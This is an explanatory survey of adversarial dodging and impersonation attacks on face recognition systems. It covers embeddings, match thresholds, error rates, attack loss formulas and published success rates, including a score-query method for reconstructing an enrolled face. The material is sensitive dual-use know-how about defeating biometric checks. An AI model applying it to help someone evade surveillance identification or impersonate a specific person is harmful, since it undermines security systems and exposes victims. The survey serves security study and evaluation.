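# Dodging and Impersonation Attacks on Face Recognition: How Verification, Identification and Watchlist Search Change the Attacker's Task

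## How a face recognition system decides that two faces match

Face recognition software works out whose face appears in an image. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search mugshot collections. The first fully automatic system dates from about fifty years ago, but the current generation dates from the mid-2010s, when developers began to train large neural networks on huge sets of photographs. About 131 million Americans use the technology every day, according to an estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

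A person may try to avoid being recognised by a face recognition system, which researchers call dodging, or to pass for a particular person, which they call impersonation. Whether dodging is far easier, as its reputation suggests, depends on what the system does with a face and on one or two numbers that the operator chooses. It therefore helps to know first how the system handles an ordinary photograph of someone who isn't trying to fool it.

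### From photograph to embedding

A face recognition system compares a new face image, called the probe, with a stored image of an enrolled person, called the reference. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, Patrick Grother (2026) describes the steps from these two images to a decision. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition software.

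The software first detects the face by finding where it is in the picture. It then aligns the face by locating a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows one surveillance image through this process, starting with about 2 million pixel values. Detection marks five landmarks, alignment leaves a crop of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), and a neural network turns that crop into 512 numbers.

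Those 512 numbers are the embedding, which engineers also call a template or feature vector. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. During training, developers feed the network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, usually tens of millions of them, so that two images of one person give similar embeddings and images of two people give dissimilar ones. After enough training, the network also works on people who were not in the training set, so an operator can enrol a new person with a single photograph.

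Early steps such as alignment matter to a system's accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that better alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed two thirds of its errors.

### The similarity score and the match threshold

The system now computes a similarity score, a number that measures how close the two embeddings are. Many systems use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which ranges from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to +1 (the same direction). If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

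A made-up example with three numbers instead of 512 shows the arithmetic. Ana's stored reference is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A new photograph of Ana gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a photograph of a stranger, Bea, gives (0, 0.28, 0.96).

- Ana against Ana: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Ana against Bea: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.168

Someone must set a match threshold before either score can be interpreted. The system declares two faces the same person if their score is at or above the threshold, and different people if it is below. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of human and machine accuracy on blurry faces, used a threshold of 0.356 for ArcFace, a widely used recognition network. With that threshold, Ana matches and Bea does not.

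Embeddings of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere, and a threshold of 0.356 accepts every point on it within about 69 degrees of Ana's reference. These points form Ana's acceptance region. Strangers rarely fall inside it because, in 512 dimensions, almost every direction is close to 90 degrees from any given one. In *FaceQSORT* (2025), a study of face tracking in video, the scores between different people averaged about 0.07, which corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees. Raising the threshold to 0.72 shrinks the acceptance region to points within 44 degrees of the reference.

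Scores from different products do not share a scale. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, warn that they are not probabilities or "percentage matches", even though the display may suggest otherwise. In a 2026 talk, Grother gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair at 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high with that algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high with it.

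### Two kinds of error

To judge a threshold, a tester runs many comparisons and plots two distributions of scores. Genuine comparisons, between images of the same person, cluster at higher scores, while impostor comparisons, between images of different people, cluster near zero. The two distributions would be fully separate in a perfect system, but in real systems their tails overlap because age, blur and bad light lower some genuine scores, and resemblance between twins or siblings raises some impostor scores.

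The threshold cuts through both humps, and each of the two error rates is the part of a hump that lies on the wrong side of the cut. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, give the standard definitions:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that score below it.

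Moving the cut to the right leaves fewer impostor scores above it and more genuine scores below it. FMR falls and FNMR rises, and moving the cut to the left does the reverse. Ana and Bea show the effect on a small scale:

| Comparison | Score | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.356 | Threshold 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reference and a new photo of Ana | 0.48 | match | match | false non-match |
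| Ana's reference and a photo of Bea | 0.168 | false match | no match | no match |

No threshold abolishes both errors where the humps overlap. Only a better network or better photographs can do that, by moving the humps apart.

An operator usually chooses a target FMR first. The tester then sorts the impostor scores from high to low and sets the threshold at the score whose rank gives that rate. With 10 million impostor scores and a target of one false match in a million, the threshold is the tenth highest score. A few unusually similar pairs therefore determine the threshold for everyone, and the FNMR follows from that threshold.

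### The threshold as policy

The system's owner has to choose the target, because mathematics alone does not determine it. In Grother's words, the threshold is "set by system owner to implement a policy", and that policy trades security against convenience. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock a phone with Face ID at about one in a million. A tool for finding missing people might reasonably accept many more false alarms if somebody checks them.

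Two recent systems both compare ArcFace embeddings by cosine similarity but use very different thresholds. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, declares a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in large crowds, requires 0.72. Its developers chose that value on 200 test pairs, where it missed 19% of the same-person pairs, and 7% of the matches it declared were wrong. Two hundred pairs are far too few to tell whether the FMR is one in a thousand or one in a million. Ana's new photograph, at 0.48, would match in *City Sentinel* but not in *Drishti*.

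Operators do not always choose the cutoff carefully, and some leave it at the default. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition service at the default cutoff of 80%, and the service matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The cutoff matters when reading an attack result because the same disguise could succeed at one setting and fail at the other.

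A single threshold does not protect everyone equally. The Federation of American Scientists describes NIST results from March 2025 in which the top-performing algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

### How accurate the systems are on honest photographs

Accuracy has improved greatly. One American developer's software missed 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 at an FMR of one in a million, but under 0.2% by 2023. In March 2026, the best algorithm on mugshots missed about 0.2% at the same FMR. Some products are less accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms and missed 1.08% of pairs of border photographs.

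In Grother's summary, a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the database holds a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the probe has limited quality problems and has not been manipulated. Grother adds caveats for twins, covered faces and attacks. The high accuracy figures therefore describe people who are not trying to fool the system, a condition that an attacker deliberately breaks.

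Still, they suggest that casual disguise is unlikely to work. Grother's test used a 2004 portrait of Grother, placed among 12 million other people's photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked that portrait first, with a high score, when the probe showed Grother in sunglasses. A 2026 repeat with ten algorithms gave the same result when the face was turned 90 degrees from the camera. A few probe photographs remained hard to match, and a search with one of them did not return the portrait among the first fifty candidates.

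Figures from public benchmarks need more caution than NIST's, because NIST keeps its test photographs private. Dai and colleagues found that many people in a popular public benchmark also appear in the photographs on which developers train their networks. A network has already learned to tell those people apart, so their impostor scores are too low. The threshold set for a given FMR is then also too low, and it accepts more impostors in the field than the benchmark suggests. When the researchers removed the overlapping people and changed nothing else, one network's FNMR rose 3.6-fold at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 13.9-fold at one in a million.

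### Three uses of the same comparison

In verification, the system compares the probe only with the reference for the identity the person claims. In closed-set identification, it compares the probe with a set of references, called a gallery, and returns the name with the highest score, assuming that the person is in the gallery. In open-set identification, it searches a gallery that may not contain the person, such as a watchlist, so it can also return "no match". Errors in open-set identification are measured per search, as the false positive and false negative identification rates (FPIR and FNIR).

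### Adversarial examples

An attacker can target the embedding directly with an adversarial example, which is an image deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong result. In the classic digital form, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. It works because the embedding depends on thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift if they all push the embedding in the same direction. The attacker's aim is to move a face's embedding out of one acceptance region or into another. Patterns that people wear, such as on glasses or stickers, are usually visible but work the same way.

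How well an attacker can choose the changes depends on what they know about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate, for every pixel, whether a change would raise or lower the score. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters, and usually designs the pattern on a different network and hopes that it also fools the real one. Researchers call a pattern's ability to fool both networks transferability.

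Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are feasible in the real world, since designers seldom publish their parameters, a fair objection for the big commercial products but less so for other systems. *City Sentinel* runs on InsightFace, an open software project, and Dai and colleagues used pretrained networks from that project's public collection in their experiments. If an operator deploys such a network unchanged, an attacker can get most of the knowledge needed for a white-box attack from the public copy.

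A further difficulty for the attacker is that the camera never records a worn pattern exactly as it was drawn. The printer shifts the colours, the light in the room changes them again, and the sensor adds noise. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured these changes in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, though for software that detects objects such as cups and stop signs, not for face recognition. They printed their patterns on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000, yet 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital pattern and its photographed print. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under controlled conditions, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next.

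Counts like these overstate the damage somewhat, because a pixel that shifts by a single shade counts as different. The effect on the attacks is a better measure. The patterns cut the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers.

The size of that drop may differ for faces, but the same problem arises. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that attacks on face recognition have proven hard to transfer to real-world scenarios, and *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes earlier work that restricted the colours of printed glasses so that the print would match the design more closely. The wearer also turns and moves closer to or further from the camera, and the alignment step then resamples the captured face into that small square crop. A worn pattern therefore needs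 a margin wide enough to stay on the right side of the threshold through all of these changes, whereas an attacker who works on a digital file needs only one image that lands there.

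## What dodging and impersonation each require

Both kinds of attack try to put a similarity score on the wrong side of the match threshold, but they work on different scores. Write s(P, R) for the score between a probe P and a reference R, and T for the threshold. If A is the attacker's own reference and V is the reference of a chosen victim, the success conditions are:

- dodging: s(P, A) < T
- impersonation: s(P, V) ≥ T

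A dodger's embedding may land anywhere outside the attacker's own acceptance region, while an impersonator's must land inside the victim's.

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) adds a condition on the attacker's unaltered face. A dodge counts only if that face matches A, and an impersonation counts only if it does not match V. This keeps testers from crediting the attack with errors the system would have made anyway.

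The made-up scores for Ana and Bea, 0.48 and 0.168 against Ana's reference, show how the threshold affects each attack. At a threshold of 0.356, Ana must lower her score by more than 0.124 to dodge, and Bea must raise hers by at least 0.188 to pass for Ana. Ana's ordinary photograph already fails to match at 0.72, and Bea's already matches at 0.15, so neither needs an attack at those thresholds.

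Closed-set identification uses no threshold, because the system always returns the name with the highest score. Dodging succeeds when any other reference scores higher than A, and impersonation succeeds when V scores highest. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) defines dodging in identification as recognition under any false identity and impersonation as recognition under one specific identity.

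### Pushing away and pulling towards

To design an adversarial pattern, a computer makes many small changes and follows those that reduce a number called the loss. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) gives the standard pair of losses, where cos is the cosine similarity between the altered face and the relevant reference:

- dodging: (1 + cos) / 2, measured against the attacker's own reference
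- impersonation: (1 − cos) / 2, measured against the victim's reference

Minimising the dodging loss pushes the embedding away from the attacker's reference, and minimising the impersonation loss pulls it towards the victim's. Ana starts with a dodging loss of 0.74 and succeeds once it falls below 0.678. Bea starts with an impersonation loss of 0.416 and succeeds once it falls to 0.322.

Neither formula contains the threshold, so the computer keeps moving the embedding after the attack has succeeded. The surplus can help a worn pattern, which needs some margin. Other researchers include a margin in the formula. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method, the loss is the threshold plus a small margin minus the score, and it becomes zero once the score reaches that sum. With a margin of 0.05, the computer would stop moving Bea's embedding towards Ana's at a score of 0.406.

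Some closed-set systems are classifiers, trained to output one of a fixed set of names. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing face recognition under attack, sets out the attacker's objectives for both classifiers and systems that compare embeddings. Against a classifier, the dodger maximises the network's error on their own name, and the impersonator minimises its error on the victim's name. Against a system that compares embeddings, the dodger increases the distance to their own stored photograph, and the impersonator reduces the distance to the victim's.

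An attack can also combine the two objectives in one formula. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) does this in its targeted attack, which pulls the face toward the target and pushes it away from the attacker. Its untargeted attack uses only the push. The push stops once the face's resemblance to the attacker is weak enough.

### The same goals under other names

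Several fields have their own words for these goals, and the words only roughly correspond.

| Where the words come from | Escaping recognition as oneself | Passing for a chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Research on face recognition attacks | dodging | impersonation |
| Machine learning in general | untargeted | targeted |
| Grother's 2026 talk | evasion | spoofing |
| International standards | concealer | impostor |

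The terms "untargeted attack" and "targeted attack" come from work on image classifiers. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) defines an untargeted attack as one that produces any output other than the original, and a targeted attack as one that produces an output chosen in advance. If the original output is a stop sign, any other label would satisfy the first definition, while the second might require a speed limit sign in particular. Such a classifier always returns a label, so a wrong answer is always another label. A face recognition system can also answer "no match", so dodging corresponds only loosely to an untargeted attack. Tong and colleagues equate the two and describe the aim of dodging as being taken for "another arbitrary face", but their formula for comparing embeddings only moves the attacker away from the attacker's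 reference and doesn't require any other face to match.

A method meant to hide someone's identity can still be "targeted", meaning that it impersonates a specific face. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), for example, presents a way to protect people's photographs from face recognition by making each photograph match a chosen face other than the person's own.

In Grother's talk, spoofing means impersonating someone else by maximising the similarity score, and evasion means minimising the score against one's own earlier enrolment to impede a gallery search. Both words also have wider uses. Guesmi and colleagues apply "evasion" to any attack that alters a finished model's input rather than corrupting its training data, which includes impersonation. The wider sense fits *DiffAttack* (2026), which has "Evasion Attacks" in its subtitle but uses a loss that favours resemblance to a chosen target, with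 a further term that penalises resemblance to the source. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* uses "spoofing" broadly too, for a test of 82 detection algorithms that covered both impersonation and evasion.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC name the attacker rather than the attack. Their standard 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines an impostor as someone who performs "a biometric impostor attack" and a concealer as someone who performs "a biometric concealment attack". This wording is current, since the ISO/IEC catalogue lists the second edition, from January 2023, as the published one.

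Those definitions rely on terms from the companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022). It defines an impostor attack as the "presentation of biometric characteristics to impersonate another individual" and concealment as the "deliberate act of not revealing one's own biometric characteristics" to a capture device. Its entry for "subversive concealer" comes closest to dodging, because it describes a person who tries to avoid a match with their own reference. Jim Wayman, an expert on the committee responsible for the vocabulary, expects a new edition in 2027 with 30 or 40 more terms, according to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*.

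The testing standard covers only attacks at the capture device. Someone who wears patterned glasses in front of a camera can count as a concealer or an impostor, but the standard does not cover someone who uploads a doctored file. Much of the machine-learning research is about doctored files.

Wayman points out that the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" depend on what the person claims, so they are not equivalent to impersonation and dodging. Suppose someone who is already on a register claims not to be, and dodges the search that should have found the earlier record. The comparison produced a false non-match, but the system falsely accepted the person's claim not to be registered.

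### What each attacker must have

A dodger needs to lower the match with their own stored photograph, and another photograph of themselves can stand in for it. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to upload a portrait and computed patterns that lowered the similarity score between the portrait with the pattern and the portrait without it. They did not use the photograph stored in the target system. Each volunteer then showed the patterns on a phone held near the mouth. The better of two versions made a commercial camera return the wrong identity in 56% of 125 trials, against 24% to 28% for three older attacks. Only five people took part, so the exact rates mean little, but the experiment confirms that an attacker can dodge without seeing the stored photograph.

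Some dodgers may not even need their own photograph. *Adversarial Camouflage* uses public photographs of 1,680 people to develop face-paint patterns meant to work on anyone. A pattern made for many faces is usually less effective than one made for a single face. In experiments by Tong and colleagues in 2021, patterned glasses made for one face fooled one ArcFace network every time, but a single design shared by 20 faces worked only 8% of the time. The success rate of patterned face masks fell much less, from 99% to 67%.

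An impersonator normally needs an image of the victim, because the attack has to produce a match to that person's face. Face images are usually easy to get. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and corporate websites as sources, and anyone can take a picture in public. Fingerprints and irises are much harder to obtain. Needing an image is more of an obstacle when the attacker wants to pass for an enrolled person whose name or appearance is unknown.

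Even then, access to the system can replace the photograph. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) assumes no prior information about the enrolled person. The attacker submits 100 face images and receives only the similarity score of each against the enrolled face. Each score reveals how far the hidden embedding points in one known direction. If embeddings had three numbers, as in Ana's example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 against three faces whose embeddings were at right angles to one another would reveal Ana's reference completely. A hundred scores cannot determine 512 numbers exactly, but they allow an estimate, which a second network turns into a picture of a face.

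The resulting pictures matched the enrolled person in 92.8% of cases on Amazon's Rekognition at a cutoff of 99, which Amazon recommends for police work. Against open-source systems with an FMR of one in a million, the success rate ranged from about 33% to 89%. The attack requires a service that returns numerical scores and allows that many queries against one person. An attacker could also use a stolen embedding in place of a photograph, but Kim and colleagues regard this as a stronger assumption because it would first require something like a data breach.

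### Five cases that test the definitions

If the software never detects a face, it computes no embedding and no score, so neither inequality applies. *Adversarial Camouflage* nevertheless describes dodging attacks as aiming "only to avoid detection". By contrast, Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, require every attack image to pass the face detector. Leonenkova and colleagues also checked that their camera still found a face.

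The authors differ because some test the comparison and others test the whole system. The ISO/IEC vocabulary limits the FNMR to completed comparisons, which excludes undetected faces. The ISO/IEC testing standard counts a concealer as successful in an identification system whenever the concealer's identity is not among those returned. An undetected face therefore counts as dodging when the whole system is tested, but not when only the comparison is. The vocabulary calls walking around the camera "capture avoidance", which is neither dodging nor impersonation.

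A person who was never enrolled cannot dodge, because they have no reference to avoid matching and "no match" is the correct answer. The vocabulary also requires a "subversive concealer" to have a reference, although a plain "concealer" only has to hide their features. Nazari and colleagues use a much broader definition, in which one face image dodges another whenever the distance between their embeddings exceeds the threshold, so ordinary photographs of two strangers count as dodging each other.

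They chose this breadth partly to cover people who want to avoid resembling somebody else. Their example is a lawyer whom a company reportedly used face recognition to keep out of its venues because the lawyer's firm represented clients suing it. The lawyer might also want to avoid matching colleagues' photographs. That would be protection against a false match, which is worth having but is not dodging in the sense used here. An unenrolled person can still impersonate someone, because impersonation depends only on the victim's reference.

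When the system mistakes the attacker for a random stranger, the attack counts as dodging if the attacker's own reference no longer matches. It is not impersonation, because the attacker did not choose the stranger. Papers on closed lists often include such a mistake in the definition of dodging, since a system that must return a name can fail only by returning the wrong one. On a watchlist, the same outcome may defeat the attacker's purpose by raising an alarm under the stranger's name. The testing standard lets testers define success as the system returning nobody, because a concealer facing a block-list may want to avoid scrutiny by a human operator.

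**Some attackers are content to match anyone enrolled**, such as an intruder at an office door that opens for every employee. The attack succeeds if at least one employee's reference scores T or higher. In machine-learning terms this is untargeted, but it is the opposite of dodging, because the door stays shut if the system finds no match. It also falls outside impersonation as defined here, which requires one chosen victim. The testing standard does treat the intruder as an impostor. Depending on the use, its measure counts either the return of the targeted identity or the return of any identity. Nazari and colleagues handle this case by giving the attacker a set of people to match, which can extend to searching for one face that matches many people.

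**An impostor who makes no effort** presents an unaltered face under another person's name and happens to match, as Bea would at a threshold of 0.15. Nazari and colleagues define impersonation only by the distance between two images, so this case counts. The before-and-after condition in *Controllable Evaluation* excludes it because the unaltered face already matched. Under the vocabulary, the person's intent makes it an impostor attack, while the same score from an innocent stranger is only a false match.

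The exclusion is the better rule for judging a disguise, because the disguise contributed nothing in the excluded cases. Apple's one-in-a-million figure for Face ID covers only random strangers of this kind, not prepared impostors. The vocabulary now avoids the old term "impostor trials" for comparisons between different people, because such trials do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors are present. Dodging has the reverse problem, since an old or blurred photograph can fail to match without any attack. Tong and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus accuracy, which counts these failures as successful dodges.

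## One-to-one verification: a single comparison against a threshold

Phones, passport gates and many office doors use verification, which accepts or rejects a face by comparing one similarity score, measured against the claimed person's reference, with a threshold. A dodger tries to push the score below the threshold, and an impersonator tries to push it above. Raising the threshold therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

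### A worked example with angles

Suppose an attacker's ordinary photograph scores 0.7 against the attacker's reference and 0 against the victim's. Its embedding then lies about 46 degrees from the attacker's reference and at right angles to the victim's. The threshold also corresponds to an angle, which is the radius of every acceptance region. A threshold of 0.3 gives a radius of about 73 degrees.

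The dodger's shortest way out is directly away from their own reference, from 46 degrees to 73. The impersonator's shortest way in is directly towards the victim's reference, from 90 degrees to 73. If g is the photograph's score against the attacker's own reference, v its score against the victim's, and T the threshold, the shortest moves are:

- dodging: arccos T − arccos g
- impersonation: arccos v − arccos T

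| Threshold | Radius of the acceptance region | Shortest move for dodging | Shortest move for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 73° | 27° | 17° |
| 0.38 | 68° | 22° | 22° |
| 0.50 | 60° | 14° | 30° |

The two moves always add up to 44 degrees, the difference between the two starting angles, and the operator's choice of threshold determines how that total is split between them. Impersonation is the shorter move at thresholds below about 0.38, and dodging is shorter above that.

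Because of this trade-off, wrongly set thresholds have distorted published results. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods for altering photographs so that face recognition fails on them. Ten used the same four thresholds from 2021, which should have given an FMR of 1%. But many of the researchers gave the networks whole photographs, without aligning and cropping the face, and on these the actual FMR was 2.3% to 5.4%. The thresholds were too low, so dodging looked harder than it was and impersonation looked easier. Correcting them more than halved two published success rates for impersonation.

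### What the example leaves out

The break-even point of 0.38 depends on the two starting scores, which differ widely between networks. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* gives average scores for two networks before any attack. With FaceNet, faces scored 0.75 against their own identity and 0.18 against the intended victim's, which puts the break-even point at 0.49. With a ResNet50 network, the scores were 0.85 and 0.66, which puts it at 0.76. Randomly chosen strangers averaged 0.68 on the ResNet50 network, so a threshold of 0.5 would be useless there. The study's impersonation patches succeeded in 54% of trials on the ResNet50 network and 27% on FaceNet, which fits the much higher similarity between strangers on the ResNet50 network.

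The example also assumes that the attacker can produce any embedding on the sphere. A real attacker can present only images of a face, perhaps with glasses or a patch, and these may not produce the embedding that the shortest path requires. A small change in angle can require a large change to the image, and vice versa.

Some experiments start the dodger further from the threshold than a real dodger would be. They compare an altered photograph with the unaltered version of the same photograph, so the score before the attack is exactly 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the dodger then has to cover 73 degrees instead of 27. A real system usually holds a different photograph of the person, and differences in age, pose and lighting already account for part of that distance.

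### Which attackers the accuracy requirements restrain

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people logging in to US government systems, require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better. The earlier requirement was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update. A system must meet the new rate for every demographic group with a single fixed threshold, so the group with the highest FMR determines the threshold for everyone. Face ID's one-in-a-million figure is much lower, but Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives it only for devices with a single enrolled appearance.

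Like Apple's figure, the rate NIST requires applies only to impostors who make no effort to look like the victim. For these impostors, the FMR limits their chance of success. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), a study of impersonation with a limited number of tries, puts the upper bound at roughly the FMR multiplied by the number of attempts.

A prepared impersonator faces no such limit. The FMR requirement raises the threshold, so the attacker has to make a longer move, but this stops only the weaker attacks. For example, the face-reconstruction attack by Kim and colleagues succeeded 92.8% of the time at Rekognition's strict cutoff because of the network it used to turn the estimated embedding into a picture. With an older network, the success rate was at most 0.6%, though it was higher at moderate cutoffs. The pictures did not look like the victims to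 people, but some scored higher than genuine pairs of photographs.

A strict FMR does not always require a high threshold, either. If the embeddings of different people pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A threshold of about 0.16 would then give an FMR of one in 10,000, and about 0.21 would give one in a million. Real thresholds must be higher because people resemble one another, but how much higher depends on the network. If the network separates strangers well, an operator could meet NIST's requirement at a threshold where impersonation still takes a smaller move than dodging.

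Neither figure limits dodging, which gets easier whenever the threshold rises. NIST recommends an FNMR below 5% but does not require it. The recommendation protects honest users from repeated failures and discourages operators from setting the threshold very high, but FNMR does not measure how well the system resists someone who is trying to fail.

A separate NIST rule for prepared impostors requires face recognition systems to include presentation attack detection, which looks for masks, printed photographs and similar tricks at the camera. The system should accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks in testing. NIST's rules on biometrics set no equivalent target for people who try to avoid a match.

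### Who gains from failing verification

The lack of such a target makes sense for a login, because someone who fails to match their own reference is only locked out briefly. Apple's phones ask for a passcode after five failed attempts, and the owner can also use the passcode from the start. NIST requires that every user have a non-biometric alternative.

A saboteur could still gain by locking out somebody else. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe evasion, their word for dodging, as an attacker altering an authorised person's image so that the system denies that person access. A fallback such as a passcode limits the damage to a nuisance.

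A false non-match helps the person in front of the camera when someone else makes the claim about who they are. For example, a police officer might compare a detained person with a photograph of a suspect, or a passport office might check an applicant against an old file under another name. A false non-match also helps a person on a watchlist, because someone who matches nobody normally passes without attention.

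Privacy is another motive. Parlayıcı and colleagues describe people who publish photographs of themselves and then discover that face recognition companies index them without consent. In *How Private is Private*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about surveillance cameras and cars that record passers-by. They evaluate methods that change a face enough to prevent recognition while preserving other information, such as expression or gaze direction.

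Much of the research on dodging therefore uses verification as a stand-in for other settings. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) write in *RobFR* that dodging is of interest mainly for evading surveillance, but they tested it on pairs of photographs because verification has a well-defined test procedure. They regarded the results as a useful guide to identification too.

### Experiments in which the attacker knows the network

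*RobFR* measured how much an attacker with full knowledge of the network must change a photograph to reverse the system's decision. Yang and colleagues tested 15 networks on the standard pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older public benchmark with 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They attacked the same-person pairs to test dodging and the different-person pairs to test impersonation. For each pair, they searched for the smallest change to one photograph that reversed the decision.

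Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, regardless of the attack method. With one standard method, the median change for ArcFace was 1.53 for dodging and 1.20 for impersonation, measured as the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. FaceNet was the exception, with 1.17 for dodging and 1.31 for impersonation. These changes are all far too small to see.

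The thresholds explain much of the variation between networks. Yang and colleagues chose each network's threshold to maximize its accuracy on the benchmark, which gave cosine thresholds from 0.16 to 0.46. On the four networks with thresholds between 0.34 and 0.42, dodging needed between 11% less and 20% more change than impersonation. On the ten networks with thresholds below 0.29, it needed 28% to 66% more, as the angle example predicts. The remaining network is an exception, since it had the highest threshold but dodging still needed 53% more change. Its scores may run high, like those of the ResNet50 network described above.

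Yang and colleagues report that impersonation is harder than dodging, but their measurements of the smallest change show the opposite for ordinary networks. They may have based this finding on their black-box tests.

Dodging became easier than impersonation on four of six further networks, which had been trained on adversarial examples. The same attack method needed changes of about 10 to 13 pixel values against these six networks, instead of 1 or 2. They were also less accurate, at 85% to 91% on unaltered pairs, compared with at least 98% for the ordinary networks. The lower accuracy may explain why dodging became easier, since a less accurate network tends to leave genuine pairs closer to the threshold.

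A more recent experiment allows a direct comparison of angles and success rates. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, attacked 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the system had classified correctly before the attack. Genuine pairs scored 0.607 on average and impostor pairs −0.009, with a threshold of 0.227. These scores correspond to angles of 53, 91 and 77 degrees, so the average dodger had to change the angle by 24 degrees to reach the threshold, and the average impersonator by 14.

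Dodging usually had to move the score farther than impersonation did, and it succeeded less often. In the strongest attack, which changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its full range, impersonation succeeded on 82.5% of pairs and dodging on 49.5%. Mahmoudifar also suggests that this difference arose because genuine pairs often scored farther from the threshold.

The result does not carry over directly to a real login. Mahmoudifar set the threshold at the equal error rate, where FMR equals FNMR, and about 8% of strangers matched without any attack. The benchmark thresholds in *RobFR* have a similar weakness, since 3,000 impostor pairs are too few to establish an FMR of one in 10,000. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier. Mahmoudifar's network missed 18% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%, so at NIST's rate it would reject a substantial share of users even without an attack.

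### Experiments in which the attacker does not know the network

In their 2025 challenge, Tremoço and colleagues designed attacks by altering photographs with a public ArcFace network, then tested them on other networks submitted by the competing teams. The private test set contained good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications and included 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks.

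Two attack methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, were used for both dodging and impersonation, so the success rates for the two goals can be compared directly. The second column below gives each network's equal error rate on unaltered photographs.

| Submitted network | Equal error rate | PI-FGSM, dodging | PI-FGSM, impersonation | SI-FGSM, dodging | SI-FGSM, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
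| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging, or disrupting a genuine match, is generally easier than impersonating a specific person. The table supports this for the first three networks, where dodging was about twice as successful as impersonation. Impersonation was more successful against the fourth, but that network could barely tell people apart even on unaltered photographs, so its results are weak evidence.

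The organisers' overall comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes two further methods that they used only for dodging. One drew a grid of black lines over the face and succeeded in 54% to 73% of cases. The other corrupted the pixel values and succeeded in 82% to nearly 100%. Neither method targets a particular face, so the damage can easily break a match but is unlikely to create one with a chosen person.

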